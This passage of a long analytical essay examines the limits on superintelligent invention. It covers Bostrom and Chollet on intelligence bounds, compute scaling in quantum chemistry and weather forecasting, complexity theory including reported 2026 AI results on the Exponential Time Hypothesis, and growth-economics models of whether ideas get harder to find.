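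Nick Bostrom's case for quality superintelligence in his 2014 book draws on people with isolated deficits, such as those who can't recognise simple tunes but are otherwise entirely normal. A person can evidently lack a particular mental talent while their general intelligence is intact, so there may be other talents that no human has ever had and that nobody misses. This argument doesn't depend on absolute closure, the idea that some problems are permanently beyond human minds. Bostrom allows that a fast mind, or a well-organised group, could eventually build a mind of higher quality, so each kind of superintelligence can reach the others indirectly. He thinks they differ in which problems each can solve directly.

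The analogy with computers supports Deutsch's conclusion less than it seems to. Yudkowsky imagines an immortal person who cannot learn linear algebra but who simulates the mathematician John von Neumann with pencil and an endless paper tape. The tape would eventually contain correct answers about linear algebra, but the person would still not understand the subject. Even an immortal mouse could in principle carry out such a simulation. If Deutsch answers that people, unlike mice, create explanations, then his conclusion rests on the separate claim that explanatory ability has no higher levels, which computer science doesn't establish.

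### "In principle, given a million years"

Even if Deutsch is right, his conclusion is about what people could understand with unlimited time. Predicting which technologies will exist requires knowing what people would find in the time they have.

Computer components already run much faster than neurons. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to the AI-risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares transistors, which can switch billions of times a second, with neurons, which fire at most about a hundred times a second. Allowing a thousand transistor operations in a row for each firing, it estimates that a machine could think 10,000 times faster than a person. At that speed, a machine would do a million years of thinking in a century. The estimate is based on how fast the components switch, and no existing AI does a human researcher's whole job at that rate.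 A human civilisation could also spend a million years on a problem, but it would have to divide the work among short lives and teach each generation from the beginning.

Differences in judgement can be much larger than this. Suppose an invention requires 20 choices in a row, with 30 options each time. There are 30²⁰, or about 3.5 × 10²⁹, possible sequences, and a machine that checked a billion a second would need 11 trillion years. Another mind might recognise most options as hopeless and in effect consider only 1.5 at each step, about as many as Stockfish does at great depth. It would have about 3,300 sequences to check and, at one a second, would finish within an hour, though it might miss the best one. Given enough time, the first machine could find everything the second can, so Deutsch would call this a difference of speed. In practice it is a difference in kind, because the first machine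 would never finish.

Understanding an invention is also easier than making it. Noahpinion, the blog of the economist Noah Smith, reports that an AI recently disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old problem in algebra, and that the mathematician Terence Tao used AI to help him understand the solution. So humans may well be able to understand, with help, much that they would not have discovered, though the machine would still be better at inventing.

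### Chollet's optimum

François Chollet, an AI researcher who designs tests of machine intelligence, argued in March 2026 that it is a mistake to picture intelligence as a ladder with humans partway up. In posts that Smith quotes, he describes intelligence as "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". In Chollet's earlier work, a learner converts experience into skill at new tasks. A more intelligent learner needs less experience to reach the same skill, but no learner can get more out of the experience than it contains. He compares improving intelligence to making a ball rounder, where at some point there is little left to improve.

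A guessing game illustrates such a bound. One player picks a number from 1 to 1,000, and the other tries to find it by asking yes-or-no questions. Asking about each number in turn can take 999 questions. Halving the range with each question takes at most 10, and no strategy can guarantee fewer.

Chollet grants that individual humans are not quite at the optimum, and that machines will have more speed, more working memory and perfect recall. But he thinks people can get most of these advantages from tools. Smith suggested something similar a year earlier. He also cites the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who think trained people are already close to the limit in forecasting elections because chance determines so much of the outcome.

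It is hard to dispute that a bound exists, but how close humans are to it is less clear, because outside simple games nobody has calculated where it lies. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) accepts that prediction has real limits but finds large differences in skill among people well below them. In a forecasting tournament run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, the best amateurs predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than the other participants predicted events 100 days ahead, so most people, at least, had room to improve. A limit on how much a mind can learn from each experiment also doesn't limit how much it can learn in total. A machine that learned no more from each experiment than a good scientist does, but could absorb the results of a million times as many, might discover far more.

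### Regularities that nobody can state

Smith replies to Chollet that machines may find a kind of knowledge that human science is badly suited to finding. Linguists spent decades looking for simple laws of human communication and made little progress. Language models then learned to write like people, although nobody can state the rules they follow. Smith calls such regularities "cloud laws", which are reliable enough for technology to exploit but too diffuse for a person to grasp or explain. He suggests that plasmas, turbulent air and whole economies might also obey some. A machine can work with the whole pattern at once, but adding more scientists would not help much, because one person has to understand each idea and then explain it to another.

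Language is an encouraging example but also a very favourable one, because people had already written trillions of words. Nothing guarantees that a plasma has patterns of this sort, or that anyone can collect enough measurements to reveal them. Smith presents the idea as a possibility.

He may, however, be overestimating how new it would be. The people who worked out how to process cassava exploited chemistry that none of them could have described. Smith himself gives the modern example of the German firm Zeiss, whose mirrors for chipmaking machines are so smooth that if one were the size of Germany, its largest bump would be a millimetre high. No one at Zeiss knows the whole method, which consists of many small tricks spread among its employees. Human groups can evidently build things that no member fully understands, but they tend to do it slowly. Henrich told Patel that cultural evolution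 can pick up even tiny advantages, though it might take a thousand years. A machine with enough sensors and data might find the same advantages much sooner, along with others too small for any human tradition to pick up.

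## What a million times more computation can and cannot calculate

Someone who knew the laws of chemistry and could solve the equations might have worked out at a desk how to process cassava, without generations of trial and error. In 1929 the physicist Paul Dirac wrote that the laws behind "the whole of chemistry" were completely known, and that the only difficulty was that they led to "equations much too complicated to be soluble". If Dirac was right, the equations already imply the properties of every possible drug, catalyst and superconductor, and someone with enough computing power could discover them by calculation instead of experiment.

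The equations are so complicated because quantum mechanics assigns a number to every possible arrangement of all the electrons in a molecule, rather than describing each electron separately. Suppose a chemist records positions very coarsely, with ten points in each of the three directions. Describing one electron then takes 1,000 numbers, two take a million, and the 42 electrons of a benzene molecule take 10¹²⁶. The observable universe has roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so no computer could store the list. Dirac recommended looking for approximations, and chemists have been developing them ever since.

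### What the factor buys

How much extra compute helps depends on how quickly the computation a method needs grows with the size of the problem. If it grows in proportion to *N*ᵏ, where *N* is the size, then *C* times more compute allows a problem *C*^(1/*k*) times larger. If it doubles with every unit added to the problem, the same increase in compute allows only log₂ *C* extra units.

| Growth of cost with size *N* | What a million times more compute allows | A method with roughly this cost |
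|---|---|---|
| *N* | 1,000,000 times larger | Molecular dynamics with short-range forces (*N* = atoms) |
| *N*³ | 100 times larger | Density functional theory (*N* = atoms) |
| *N*⁴ | 32 times finer | Weather models (*N* = grid points in each direction) |
| *N*⁷ | 7 times larger | Coupled cluster theory, in the version called CCSD(T) (*N* = atoms) |
| 2ᴺ | 20 units larger | Trying every setting of *N* on-off switches |

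Molecular dynamics treats atoms as balls that push and pull on their neighbours according to simple rules. Density functional theory, the most widely used method for electrons, replaces the enormous list of possible electron arrangements with the density of electrons at each point in space. Coupled cluster theory accounts for how electrons avoid one another, and chemists call one version of it, CCSD(T), their gold standard. A million times more compute would extend CCSD(T) from molecules of 20 atoms to molecules of about 144, still far fewer than the 788 atoms in insulin, a small protein.

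Exact solutions are harder still. In 2024 Hong Gao and colleagues solved the equations for propane, which has three carbon atoms, using the simplest standard description of its electrons. They had to handle about 1.3 trillion arrangements of those electrons. Butane, with one more carbon atom, has 11,000 times as many, and pentane, with two more, has 127 million times as many. A machine a million times more powerful could therefore solve butane but not pentane.

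Even in the top row of the table, the gain is smaller than it looks. Molecular dynamics advances in steps of about two femtoseconds, or two millionths of a billionth of a second, and each step depends on the one before. One simulated second takes 500 trillion steps. At a microsecond per step, roughly the speed of the fastest special-purpose machines, that takes 16 years. A million extra processors would let chemists simulate more atoms, but the steps would still have to run one after another.

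The table also counts physical operations, not effective compute. Genewein and colleagues calculate that, if current trends hold, the cost of running a fixed AI workload will fall at least fourfold a year, or a millionfold in ten years. But most of that fall comes from better AI algorithms, which don't speed up a conventional chemistry program. Hardware alone improves 1.5-fold a year, and at that rate a millionfold gain takes 34 years.

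### Errors that more compute doesn't remove

A bigger computer lets chemists apply a method to larger molecules, but it doesn't make the method's approximations more accurate. The computational physicist who writes as titotal made this point in *Bandgaps, Brains, and Bioweapons* (2023). A material's band gap is the energy an electron needs before it can carry current, and it determines whether the material is a metal, a semiconductor or an insulator. The standard forms of density functional theory put silicon's band gap at about half its true value. The theory would be exact if physicists knew the form of one term, but they have to guess it, and running the calculation for longer adds decimal places without correcting the resulting error.

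Small errors in a calculated energy barrier can matter a great deal, because the speed of a chemical reaction depends exponentially on the barrier the molecules have to cross. At room temperature, an error of 1 kilocalorie per mole changes the predicted speed about fivefold, and an error of 3 changes it about 160-fold. A chemist looking for a catalyst could easily pick the wrong candidate as a result.

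titotal concludes that a superintelligence would face the same trade-off between cost and accuracy, and would need experiments before it could design anything as complicated as a bioweapon. This is persuasive about the methods people have now. However, people invented those methods, and physicists have since found more expensive ones that get most band gaps nearly right. A better mind might find cheaper ones. The hardest cases are materials in which the electrons influence one another strongly, such as the high-temperature superconductors, because there all the usual approximations become unreliable.

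### Chaos and the forecast horizon

Some systems are hard to predict even when the equations are easy to solve. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. Let δ be the error in the initial measurement, Δ the largest error that still leaves a useful forecast, and λ the rate at which errors grow. The forecast horizon is then about

*T* ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

Each tenfold improvement in the measurement therefore adds the same amount of time to the prediction. Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, illustrates this in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (2023). In an idealised pinball machine, uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold with each bounce. Someone who knew the starting position to within the width of an atom would lose track of the ball after about 12 bounces. A measurement a million times finer, if physics allowed one, would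 add eight or nine more bounces.

More compute doesn't help much here, because the forecaster lacks information. A faster computer can solve the equations more accurately, but it can't supply the missing decimal places of the starting position. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* notes that many kinds of forecast need exponentially more measurements to reach further ahead.

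In weather forecasts, errors in large features such as storms double roughly every two days. A millionfold improvement in precision offsets about 20 doublings, so by the formula it would add 40 days. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that this is far too optimistic, because errors in small eddies grow faster and then spread to larger ones. In the standard theory of turbulence, the time an error takes to spread to eddies twice as large is proportional to their size to the power 2/3. If the last doubling in size takes a day, the one before it takes 0.63 days and the one before that 0.40, and the infinite series adds up to only 2.7 days. Measuring smaller eddies therefore adds less and less time, and there is a limit to how far ahead forecasts can reach. Fuqing Zhang and colleagues estimated in 2019 that this limit is about two weeks for day-to-day weather, compared with about ten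 days for the best forecasts then.

That limit may not be final. In 2025 Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim tested GraphCast, a Google DeepMind forecasting program trained on about four decades of weather data. When they adjusted the starting conditions to make the forecasts as accurate as possible, the forecasts stayed useful for more than 30 days. But they used the weather that followed to make the adjustments, which a real forecaster can't do. GraphCast may also leave out the fast growth of small errors that Lorenz described.

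Inventors can often avoid having to predict chaotic behavior. Nobody can predict each eddy behind a wing, but engineers need only the average drag, which is much easier to calculate. Good pinball players trap the ball on a raised flipper and aim from there, so they don't have to predict 12 bounces. Unlike weather forecasters, who have to predict the atmosphere as it is, inventors can also choose designs that behave predictably.

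### Worst cases and typical ones

Gwern Branwen argues in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that results about computational difficulty are weak evidence about how capable a machine could become. Most of these results concern the worst case as problems grow without limit, but a machine may need only a good answer to a typical problem of moderate size. Humans face the same limits, yet some engineers are much better than others.

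The best-known hard problems are the NP-complete ones. A proposed solution to such a problem is easy to check, but a fast method that always found one would also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody has a fast method. One example is the travelling salesman problem, which is to find a short route through a list of cities. For a list of 1,904,711 towns and cities around the world, the best route anyone has found is at most 0.05% longer than the shortest possible. *AI and Intro Theory* (2025), a post on two theorists' blog, Computational Complexity, observes that software can now solve many practical NP-complete problems, or come close, so a proof of NP-completeness is no longer a reason to give up on solving a problem.

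Researchers focused on worst cases partly for convenience. *Galactus the Devourer* (Recht, 2026) recounts that in 1965 the mathematician Jack Edmonds needed a definition of a "good" algorithm. He asked for a limit on running time that held at every problem size, so that nobody could rig the comparison with a few unusually hard examples. He also warned that a rigid rule might exclude useful methods, and mentioned the simplex method for planning problems. Mathematicians later constructed examples on which the simplex method takes exponentially many steps, but it usually works well in practice and companies still use it.

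Better algorithms can also achieve more than better computers. The mathematician Martin Grötschel described a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003. Faster computers contributed a factor of about 1,000 to this 43-million-fold improvement, and better algorithms a factor of about 43,000. In chemistry, Christoph Riplinger and colleagues wrote a version of CCSD(T) that ignores most pairs of distant electrons, since electrons that are far apart hardly affect one another. In 2013 they applied it to a whole protein of 644 atoms, many more than the original method could handle with a million times more compute.

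But some typical problems are hard. Encryption depends on them, since anyone can create a secret key in an instant and no one else should be able to guess it. A common type of key has 128 bits, and trying every possible key takes 2¹²⁸ steps. A million times more compute is equivalent to shortening the key by about 20 bits, which still leaves about 2¹⁰⁸ steps. Gwern's argument is strongest for problems that have some regularity to exploit, and cryptographers design their problems to have none.

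### Learned shortcuts

Proteins show how much such regularities can help. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. If each link in a chain of 100 could take three positions, the chain would have 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, possible shapes. Computer scientists have proved that finding the best shape is NP-hard even in simplified models, meaning it is at least as hard as the NP-complete problems. Real proteins still often fold in less than a second.

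DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which won a prediction contest in 2020, typically places the backbone of a protein to within about one ångström, less than the width of most atoms. It learned from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had determined over half a century. It compares a protein with its evolutionary relatives to work out which parts touch, without trying every shape or simulating the folding. This works because real proteins are far from the worst case. A protein that folded unreliably would usually have been useless to the organism, so evolution tended to eliminate it.

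The shortcut still depended on all that laboratory work, and a new class of materials may have no such archive to learn from. Researchers can sometimes create one by calculation instead. In 2025 a Microsoft team trained a network called Skala on very accurate calculations for small molecules, so that it could supply the unknown term in density functional theory. For these molecules, it came close to gold-standard accuracy with about as much computation as the ordinary theory. This is a very good use of compute, because chemists run the most demanding calculations once and can reuse the result. But it can only work where those calculations are accurate, and there is no reliable way to do them for a high-temperature superconductor.

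Learned shortcuts don't remove the limits set by chaos either. GraphCast makes a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one chip, and it beat the leading conventional model of its time on most measures. Forecasts came to require much less computation, but their useful range increased only modestly.

### Quantum computers

A quantum computer could avoid the list of 10¹²⁶ numbers because its own parts obey quantum mechanics and can stand in for the electrons. Joonho Lee and colleagues estimated in 2021 that a machine with four million qubits, the quantum equivalent of bits, could calculate the energy of FeMoco in under four days. FeMoco is a cluster of metal and sulphur atoms that bacteria use to turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia. The experiments so far are much smaller. In *Updates!*, the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes a team that used a 103-qubit processor to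 study how information spreads among many particles and reported a verifiable speedup over ordinary computers. Another team measured 3,050 photons in an experiment that ordinary computers apparently can't imitate, but ordinary computers would also need exponential time to check the results directly.

It isn't clear how much of chemistry needs a quantum computer. In 2023, Seunghoon Lee and colleagues looked for evidence that quantum computers have an exponential advantage in finding the lowest-energy states of molecules, but did not find evidence of a general one. Approximations on ordinary computers are often good enough, and the hardest molecules may be hard for quantum computers too.

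Quantum computers also can't search a huge number of possibilities at once. The best quantum method for searching without any clues takes the square root of the usual number of steps. With that method, a millionfold increase in computation would add 40 switches rather than 20 in the last row of the table. Quantum computers have larger advantages only on problems with a special structure. Genewein and colleagues' list of recent AI results includes a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture. The conjecture implies that an ordinary computer can approximately match a quantum one on most inputs without vastly more lookups, if the algorithm can learn about its input only by looking up one piece at a time.

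### The fall of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Most of the limits that computer scientists rely on are conjectures, and in October 2026 AI disproved one of the most widely used, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed it in 1999. It concerns a problem called 3-SAT, which is to find out whether *n* on-off switches can be set so that they obey every rule on a list. Each rule involves at most three switches. For example, a rule might require that at least one of three conditions holds, such as switch 4 being on, switch 7 being off or switch 9 being on.

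Trying every setting of *n* switches takes 2ⁿ steps. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes a 1985 algorithm that takes about 1.618ⁿ, so a million times more compute can handle 29 more switches instead of 20. The hypothesis was that every faster algorithm would still take exponential time. Precisely, it states that for some constant ε > 0, no algorithm can solve every 3-SAT problem in O(2^(ε*n*)) steps. Researchers used this assumption to derive limits for hundreds of other problems.

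On October 26, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that a model had disproved it. According to Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model had found the core of its algorithm ten days earlier without human input, in 14 million tokens of output. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the same bound for both companies' algorithms, where *C* is some constant:

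steps ≤ 2^(*C* *n* log log *n* / √log *n*)

The exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of *n*, which is enough to refute the hypothesis, but the difference in growth is slight. Even if *C* were 1, the bound for a million switches would be about 2^706,000 steps instead of 2^1,000,000.

*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) explains one version of OpenAI's method with a three-switch puzzle. The first rule requires at least one of switches 1 and 2 to be on, and the second requires the same of switches 2 and 3. Of the eight possible settings, five obey both rules. If the rules had no switch in common, we could count the good settings for each rule separately and multiply, but they share switch 2. The method therefore adds a dial, *T*, that gradually replaces switch 2 with switch 3 in the second rule. At *T* = 1 the rules no longer share a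 switch, so the count is 3 × 1 = 3. As the dial turns, the result follows the line 5 − 2*T*. The value and slope at *T* = 1 are enough to work back to the original problem at *T* = 0, where the answer is 5. Larger problems produce curves instead of lines, and most of the proof is about reconstructing a curve with less work than trying every setting.

The OpenAI and Anthropic algorithms beat exhaustive search only on problems too large for any computer to store. The computer scientist Stefan Szeider (*OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*) calculated from OpenAI's paper that the version of its algorithm with the best bound is still an exhaustive search for any problem with fewer than 2^131071 switches and rules, a number with more than 39,000 digits. Voss (2026), in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*, reports that Anthropic's algorithm beats exhaustive search only above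 10^10,000 switches. So although the algorithms refute a limit that most experts believed in, they don't speed up any calculation that anyone actually does.

Much of the theory built on the hypothesis also survives in a slightly weaker form. Brunner and colleagues propose going back to a conjecture from 1990, which is equivalent to saying that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(*n*^*c*) steps for any fixed *c* below 1, such as 0.99. The new algorithms are consistent with this conjecture, and many of the old limits follow from it with slightly smaller exponents.

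On November 23, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed another suspected limit when both released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the claim that NP-complete problems have no fast general solution (P ≠ NP). Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, writes that the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis had lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95%, and that the VP ≠ VNP result raised it to 96%. P ≠ NP remains unproved. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth for Hyperclique and Orthogonal Vectors* (2026) notes that current techniques are far from proving limits on general computation without unproved assumptions. Claims that computational hardness would limit a future machine therefore usually rely on the fact that people, and now AI systems, have failed to find a faster method.

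An impractical algorithm can also be followed by a practical one. In 1979 Leonid Khachiyan gave the first method for the planning problems mentioned earlier that is fast even in the worst case, by Edmonds's standard. It was too slow in practice, but five years later Narendra Karmarkar found one that was fast both in the worst case and in practice. Nothing similar has yet happened with 3-SAT. Cook (2026) reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH* that by late November Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass had written an elementary 18-page refutation of the hypothesis, with extensive help from ChatGPT. Their refutation makes the result easier to understand, but it doesn't make the algorithm practical. Dias and Lima also prove that the version with the dial needs at least 2^(*c*√*n*) steps on typical random problems, for some constant *c*. If *c* were 1, a problem with 10,000 switches would take at least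 2¹⁰⁰ steps, though this limit doesn't apply to OpenAI's other versions.

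## Whether the search for new ideas runs dry

Karmarkar's method and the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis both came from new ideas, which running the old methods for longer could not have produced. More computing power can help a mind look for such ideas, but good ones may become rarer as the search goes on. Economists who study growth often treat research as a lottery. Each attempt draws an idea at random from all possible ideas, and people use the best one drawn so far. A million times more thinking then means a million times more draws. How much the best draw improves depends on how rare the very best ideas are.

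### The best of many draws

If researchers who have drawn 1,000 ideas go on to draw a billion, the expected quality of their best idea changes by very different amounts under four standard distributions of idea quality.

| Distribution of quality | Expected best of 1,000 | Expected best of 1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 0.999 | 0.999999999 |
| Normal (mean 0, standard deviation 1) | 3.2 | 6.1 |
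| Exponential (mean 1) | 7.5 | 21.3 |
| Pareto (exponent 2) | 56 | 56,000 |

The results differ because the distributions have different tails, meaning different shares of ideas above some high level of quality. Uniform quality cannot exceed 1, and the expected best of a thousand draws is already close to that. In the exponential distribution, the share of ideas better than *x* is e⁻ˣ. The expected best of *K* draws is then 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/*K*, which is close to ln *K* + 0.58, so a millionfold increase in draws always adds about 13.8. In the Pareto distribution with exponent 2, the share of ideas better than *x* is 1/*x*², which shrinks much more slowly as *x* grows. The expected best is about √(π*K*), so a million times as many draws make the best idea a thousand times better. Returns diminish in all four rows, but the expected best approaches a limit only in the first.

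In *Recipes and Economic Growth*, the economist Charles Jones (2022) proves a theorem that helps explain these numbers. After *K* independent draws, the chance that the next one beats the record is about 1/*K*, whatever the distribution. Adding up these chances from the thousandth draw to the billionth gives ln 1,000,000, or about 14 new records, in every row of the table. The tail determines only how large each record is. In the exponential row, a new record beats the old one by 1 on average. In the Pareto row, it is typically about 1.65 times as good as the old one, so 14 new records improve the best draw roughly a thousandfold.

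Nobody knows which row describes invention, because the ideas people have found so far show only part of the distribution. Statisticians have a similar problem when they estimate how many species remain unseen.

### Kortum's search model

In the decades before the 1990s, employment in American research grew sixfold, while patenting and productivity growth stayed roughly constant. *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (Kortum, 1997) explains this by modeling research as a lottery. Researchers sample possible production techniques, and a technique leads to a patent only if it beats the one already in use.

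If the number of researchers never changed, the total number of draws would grow steadily and breakthroughs would become rarer. A draw made after a hundred years would be about a hundredth as likely to set a record as one made after the first year. When the number of researchers grows exponentially, the extra draws make up for the falling chance, and breakthroughs arrive at a constant rate.

A steady flow of breakthroughs produces constant percentage growth only if each one improves technology by the same percentage on average, which in Kortum's model requires a Pareto tail. If the total number of draws grows at rate *g* and the Pareto exponent is β, the best technique improves at rate *g*/β. With β = 2, 4% more draws a year would improve technology by 2% a year. With an exponential tail, the same growth in draws would add a fixed amount each year, so the percentage rate would sink towards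 zero. In Kortum's model, then, percentage growth fades if the research community stays the same size, but can continue if the community keeps growing and the tail is thick enough.

### Recombination

The number of possible ideas may also grow, because new ideas are often combinations of old ones. Ten goods make 45 pairs, while a thousand make 499,500. *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History*, a 2018 paper on the Industrial Revolution, assumes that each good, or combination of up to four goods, has a small fixed chance of yielding a valuable new good. In the model, the economy stagnates for a very long time and then suddenly starts growing fast.

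That model puts no limit on how many combinations people can try. The economist Martin Weitzman added one in 1998. In his model, researchers also make new ideas by combining old ones, but they have to work on each combination before they can use it. The combinations soon outnumber what people could work through, so growth depends on how many they can process. On this view, inventors would not run short of ideas to try, and a machine that could process far more combinations would relieve the constraint on growth, at least where the processing consists of thought rather than experiments.

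Jones combines Weitzman's recipes with Kortum's search. If a recipe can include or omit each of *N* ingredients, there are 2ᴺ possible recipes. Most of them are useless, and Jones repeats a remark attributed to the economist George Akerlof, who asked whether most combinations weren't like chicken ice cream. But the number of recipes grows so fast that a thin tail no longer matters much. Ten ingredients make about a thousand recipes, and thirty make about a billion. In the exponential row of the table, the quality of the best recipe rises from 7.5 to about 21, so tripling the ingredients nearly triples the quality. If the number of ingredients grows by a constant percentage each year, so does the quality of the best recipe, even without Kortum's Pareto tail.

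This result doesn't hold for every distribution. If the tail is thinner still, as in the Gompertz distribution that demographers use for human lifespans, even this rapid increase in recipes produces only linear growth. With a slightly thicker tail, such as the lognormal's, growth speeds up without limit.

Jones tests the two theories on patents. Kortum's model predicts a constant flow of patents, and American inventors received about 40,000 in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985. But in 2019 they received 186,000. A separate count of breakthrough patents, based on how new their text was and how closely later patents resembled them, rose more than twentyfold over a century. These increases fit a thin tail, where each new record is only slightly better than the last and growth requires more and more of them. The evidence is fairly weak, since changes in the law made patents easier to get, and the count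 of breakthroughs hardly changed between 1950 and 1980.

If a machine with a million times more computing power simply tests a million times as many recipes, it can cover only 20 more ingredients, because each ingredient doubles the number of possible recipes, as with the on-off switches. Jones gets steady growth by assuming that each researcher deals with a certain number of new ingredients a year, and so with an exponentially growing number of recipes. He defends this by suggesting that people can dismiss chicken ice cream at a glance, much as chess grandmasters dismiss bad moves. He therefore assumes the good judgement that made computer chess strong. His model also implies that new ingredients are very valuable, because each adds so many possible recipes. A newly discovered effect, such as high-temperature superconductivity, is one such ingredient, and recombination alone would not have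 supplied it.

### Evidence that ideas get harder to find

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) contains the best-known measurements. Its main example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" defines research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of researchers working on it. In the 2017 working-paper version, it falls by about 6.8% a year for chips and about 5% a year for the yields of crops such as corn and wheat. For the American economy as a whole, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while growth has slowed somewhat, so research productivity has fallen 41-fold. It has also fallen in more than 85% of the firms studied.

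These numbers depend on measuring progress in percentages. Intel's first microprocessor, in 1971, had about 2,300 transistors, so doubling it meant adding 2,300 more, while doubling a modern chip means adding billions. Productivity has risen enormously if it is measured in transistors added per researcher. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge this and say that a more accurate title for their paper would have asked whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. They also suggest that productivity in chipmaking may have fallen so fast partly because research effort rose so fast, which used up the easier improvements sooner.

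The philosopher Nicholas Rescher had proposed a general rule of this sort in *Scientific Progress* (1978). His law of logarithmic returns holds that the number of first-rate discoveries grows only with the logarithm of the total effort, so science needs exponentially growing resources to keep making them at a steady pace. The lottery gives the same law if a first-rate discovery is a draw that beats all earlier draws. Multiplying the number of draws by a million then adds about 14 such discoveries. Rescher expected science to slow down rather than end, as each step required more resources, partly because new discoveries need ever more powerful instruments.

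David Thorstad, another philosopher, used the evidence to argue against Good's intelligence explosion in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). An explosion requires each improvement in a machine to lead to the next at least as quickly, over many rounds. If good ideas keep getting harder to find, the machine's ability has to grow faster than the difficulty every time. Thorstad adds that a single slow step can hold up the whole process, that hardware has physical limits, and that exponential growth in hardware has often produced only linear gains in performance. He doesn't claim to have proved an explosion impossible, but he thinks its defenders need much stronger evidence than they have offered.

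Genewein and colleagues, citing Thorstad, call sustained growth of this kind a strong assumption. They expect that friction would normally turn it into an S-curve long before it approached infinity, but they think nobody knows when the friction would set in.

### A century in a decade

Ideas can get harder to find and still arrive faster if the number of researchers grows quickly enough. Human research effort has grown by only about 4% a year, and it took roughly 75 years to increase 23-fold in the United States. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows tenfold a year, which is a 23-fold increase in about 16 months. If it kept growing at that rate for ten years, there could be ten billion AI instances for each one running today, which is more than the number of people on Earth.

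William MacAskill, a philosopher, and Fin Moorhouse, a researcher, try to work out what this would do to technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, use a standard equation from growth economics:

*g* = α × *S*^λ × *A*^(−β)

Here *A* is the level of technology, *g* is its growth rate, *S* is research effort and α is a constant. The values of λ and β, 0.75 and 2.4, follow Bloom and colleagues. λ allows for duplicated work, so a hundred times as many researchers make progress only about 32 times as fast. β reflects ideas getting harder to find, so each time *A* doubles, the same research effort produces a growth rate about a fifth as high.

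They define a century of progress as what a hundred years would bring if human research effort kept growing at 4% a year. In the equation, technology then improves by 1.25% a year, or about 3.5-fold over the century. To fit this into ten years, research effort would have to increase by a factor of at least 600.

MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a decade that begins when AI systems together contribute as much to research as all human researchers. In their conservative scenario, training runs have stopped growing by then, and AI does not speed up its own development. Better algorithms and more chips for running AI still increase its research effort fivefold a year, or about ten million times over the decade. They calculate that this would produce more than 300 years' worth of progress at the usual rate.

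On a path of steady growth, the equation makes *A* proportional to *S*^(λ/β). With these values, a tenfold increase in research effort eventually about doubles the level of technology, equivalent to a little under 60 years of ordinary progress at 1.25% a year. Six such increases yield about 345 years. Years of progress therefore grow with the logarithm of research effort, much as Rescher would have expected. Machines could make a century of progress in a decade only because their research effort could grow by several orders of magnitude in that time.

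This also means that the argument doesn't need the runaway feedback that Thorstad attacks. If research effort rose in proportion to technology, the growth rate would vary as *A*^(λ − β), so growth would speed up only if λ were larger than β. For the whole economy, λ is 0.75 and β is 2.4, so the equation supports Thorstad. Software may be different. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite estimates that doubling the research effort on software usually more than doubles its efficiency. They give roughly even odds that AI research done by AI would accelerate, though their conservative scenario leaves out this acceleration.

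The equation is more debatable. Kortum's model leads to it when λ is 1 and the tail is Pareto. Jones's recipe model leads to an equation of the same form with a thin tail, as long as more research means evaluating more new ingredients. But if machines only drew more ideas from a fixed exponential distribution, ten million times as many draws would add just 16 to the quality of the best one. Bloom and colleagues' value for β comes from 1930 to 2015, when research effort rose about 20-fold, and the forecast applies it to a ten-million-fold increase.

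MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider a version in which the growth rate depends on the logarithm of research effort, because most remaining tasks have to wait for experiments. Ten million times more effort would then raise growth from 1.5% to 19.6% a year, still more than the tenfold speed-up they need. But this version leaves out the fact that ideas get harder to find, and they concede that the case is no longer clear once they add this back.

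Even if the forecast is right, a century of progress means a 3.5-fold rise in economic productivity. An economy could achieve that by making existing technologies much cheaper, so the equation can't show whether machines would invent new kinds of technology.

### Many researchers in the same place

All these models count researchers but don't account for whether they look in different places. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* that this omission is serious. They analysed 7.2 million computer science papers published between 1990 and 2025. They counted a noun as a living idea if it appeared in at least ten abstracts in each of two consecutive years, and as dead if it then dropped out for three years.

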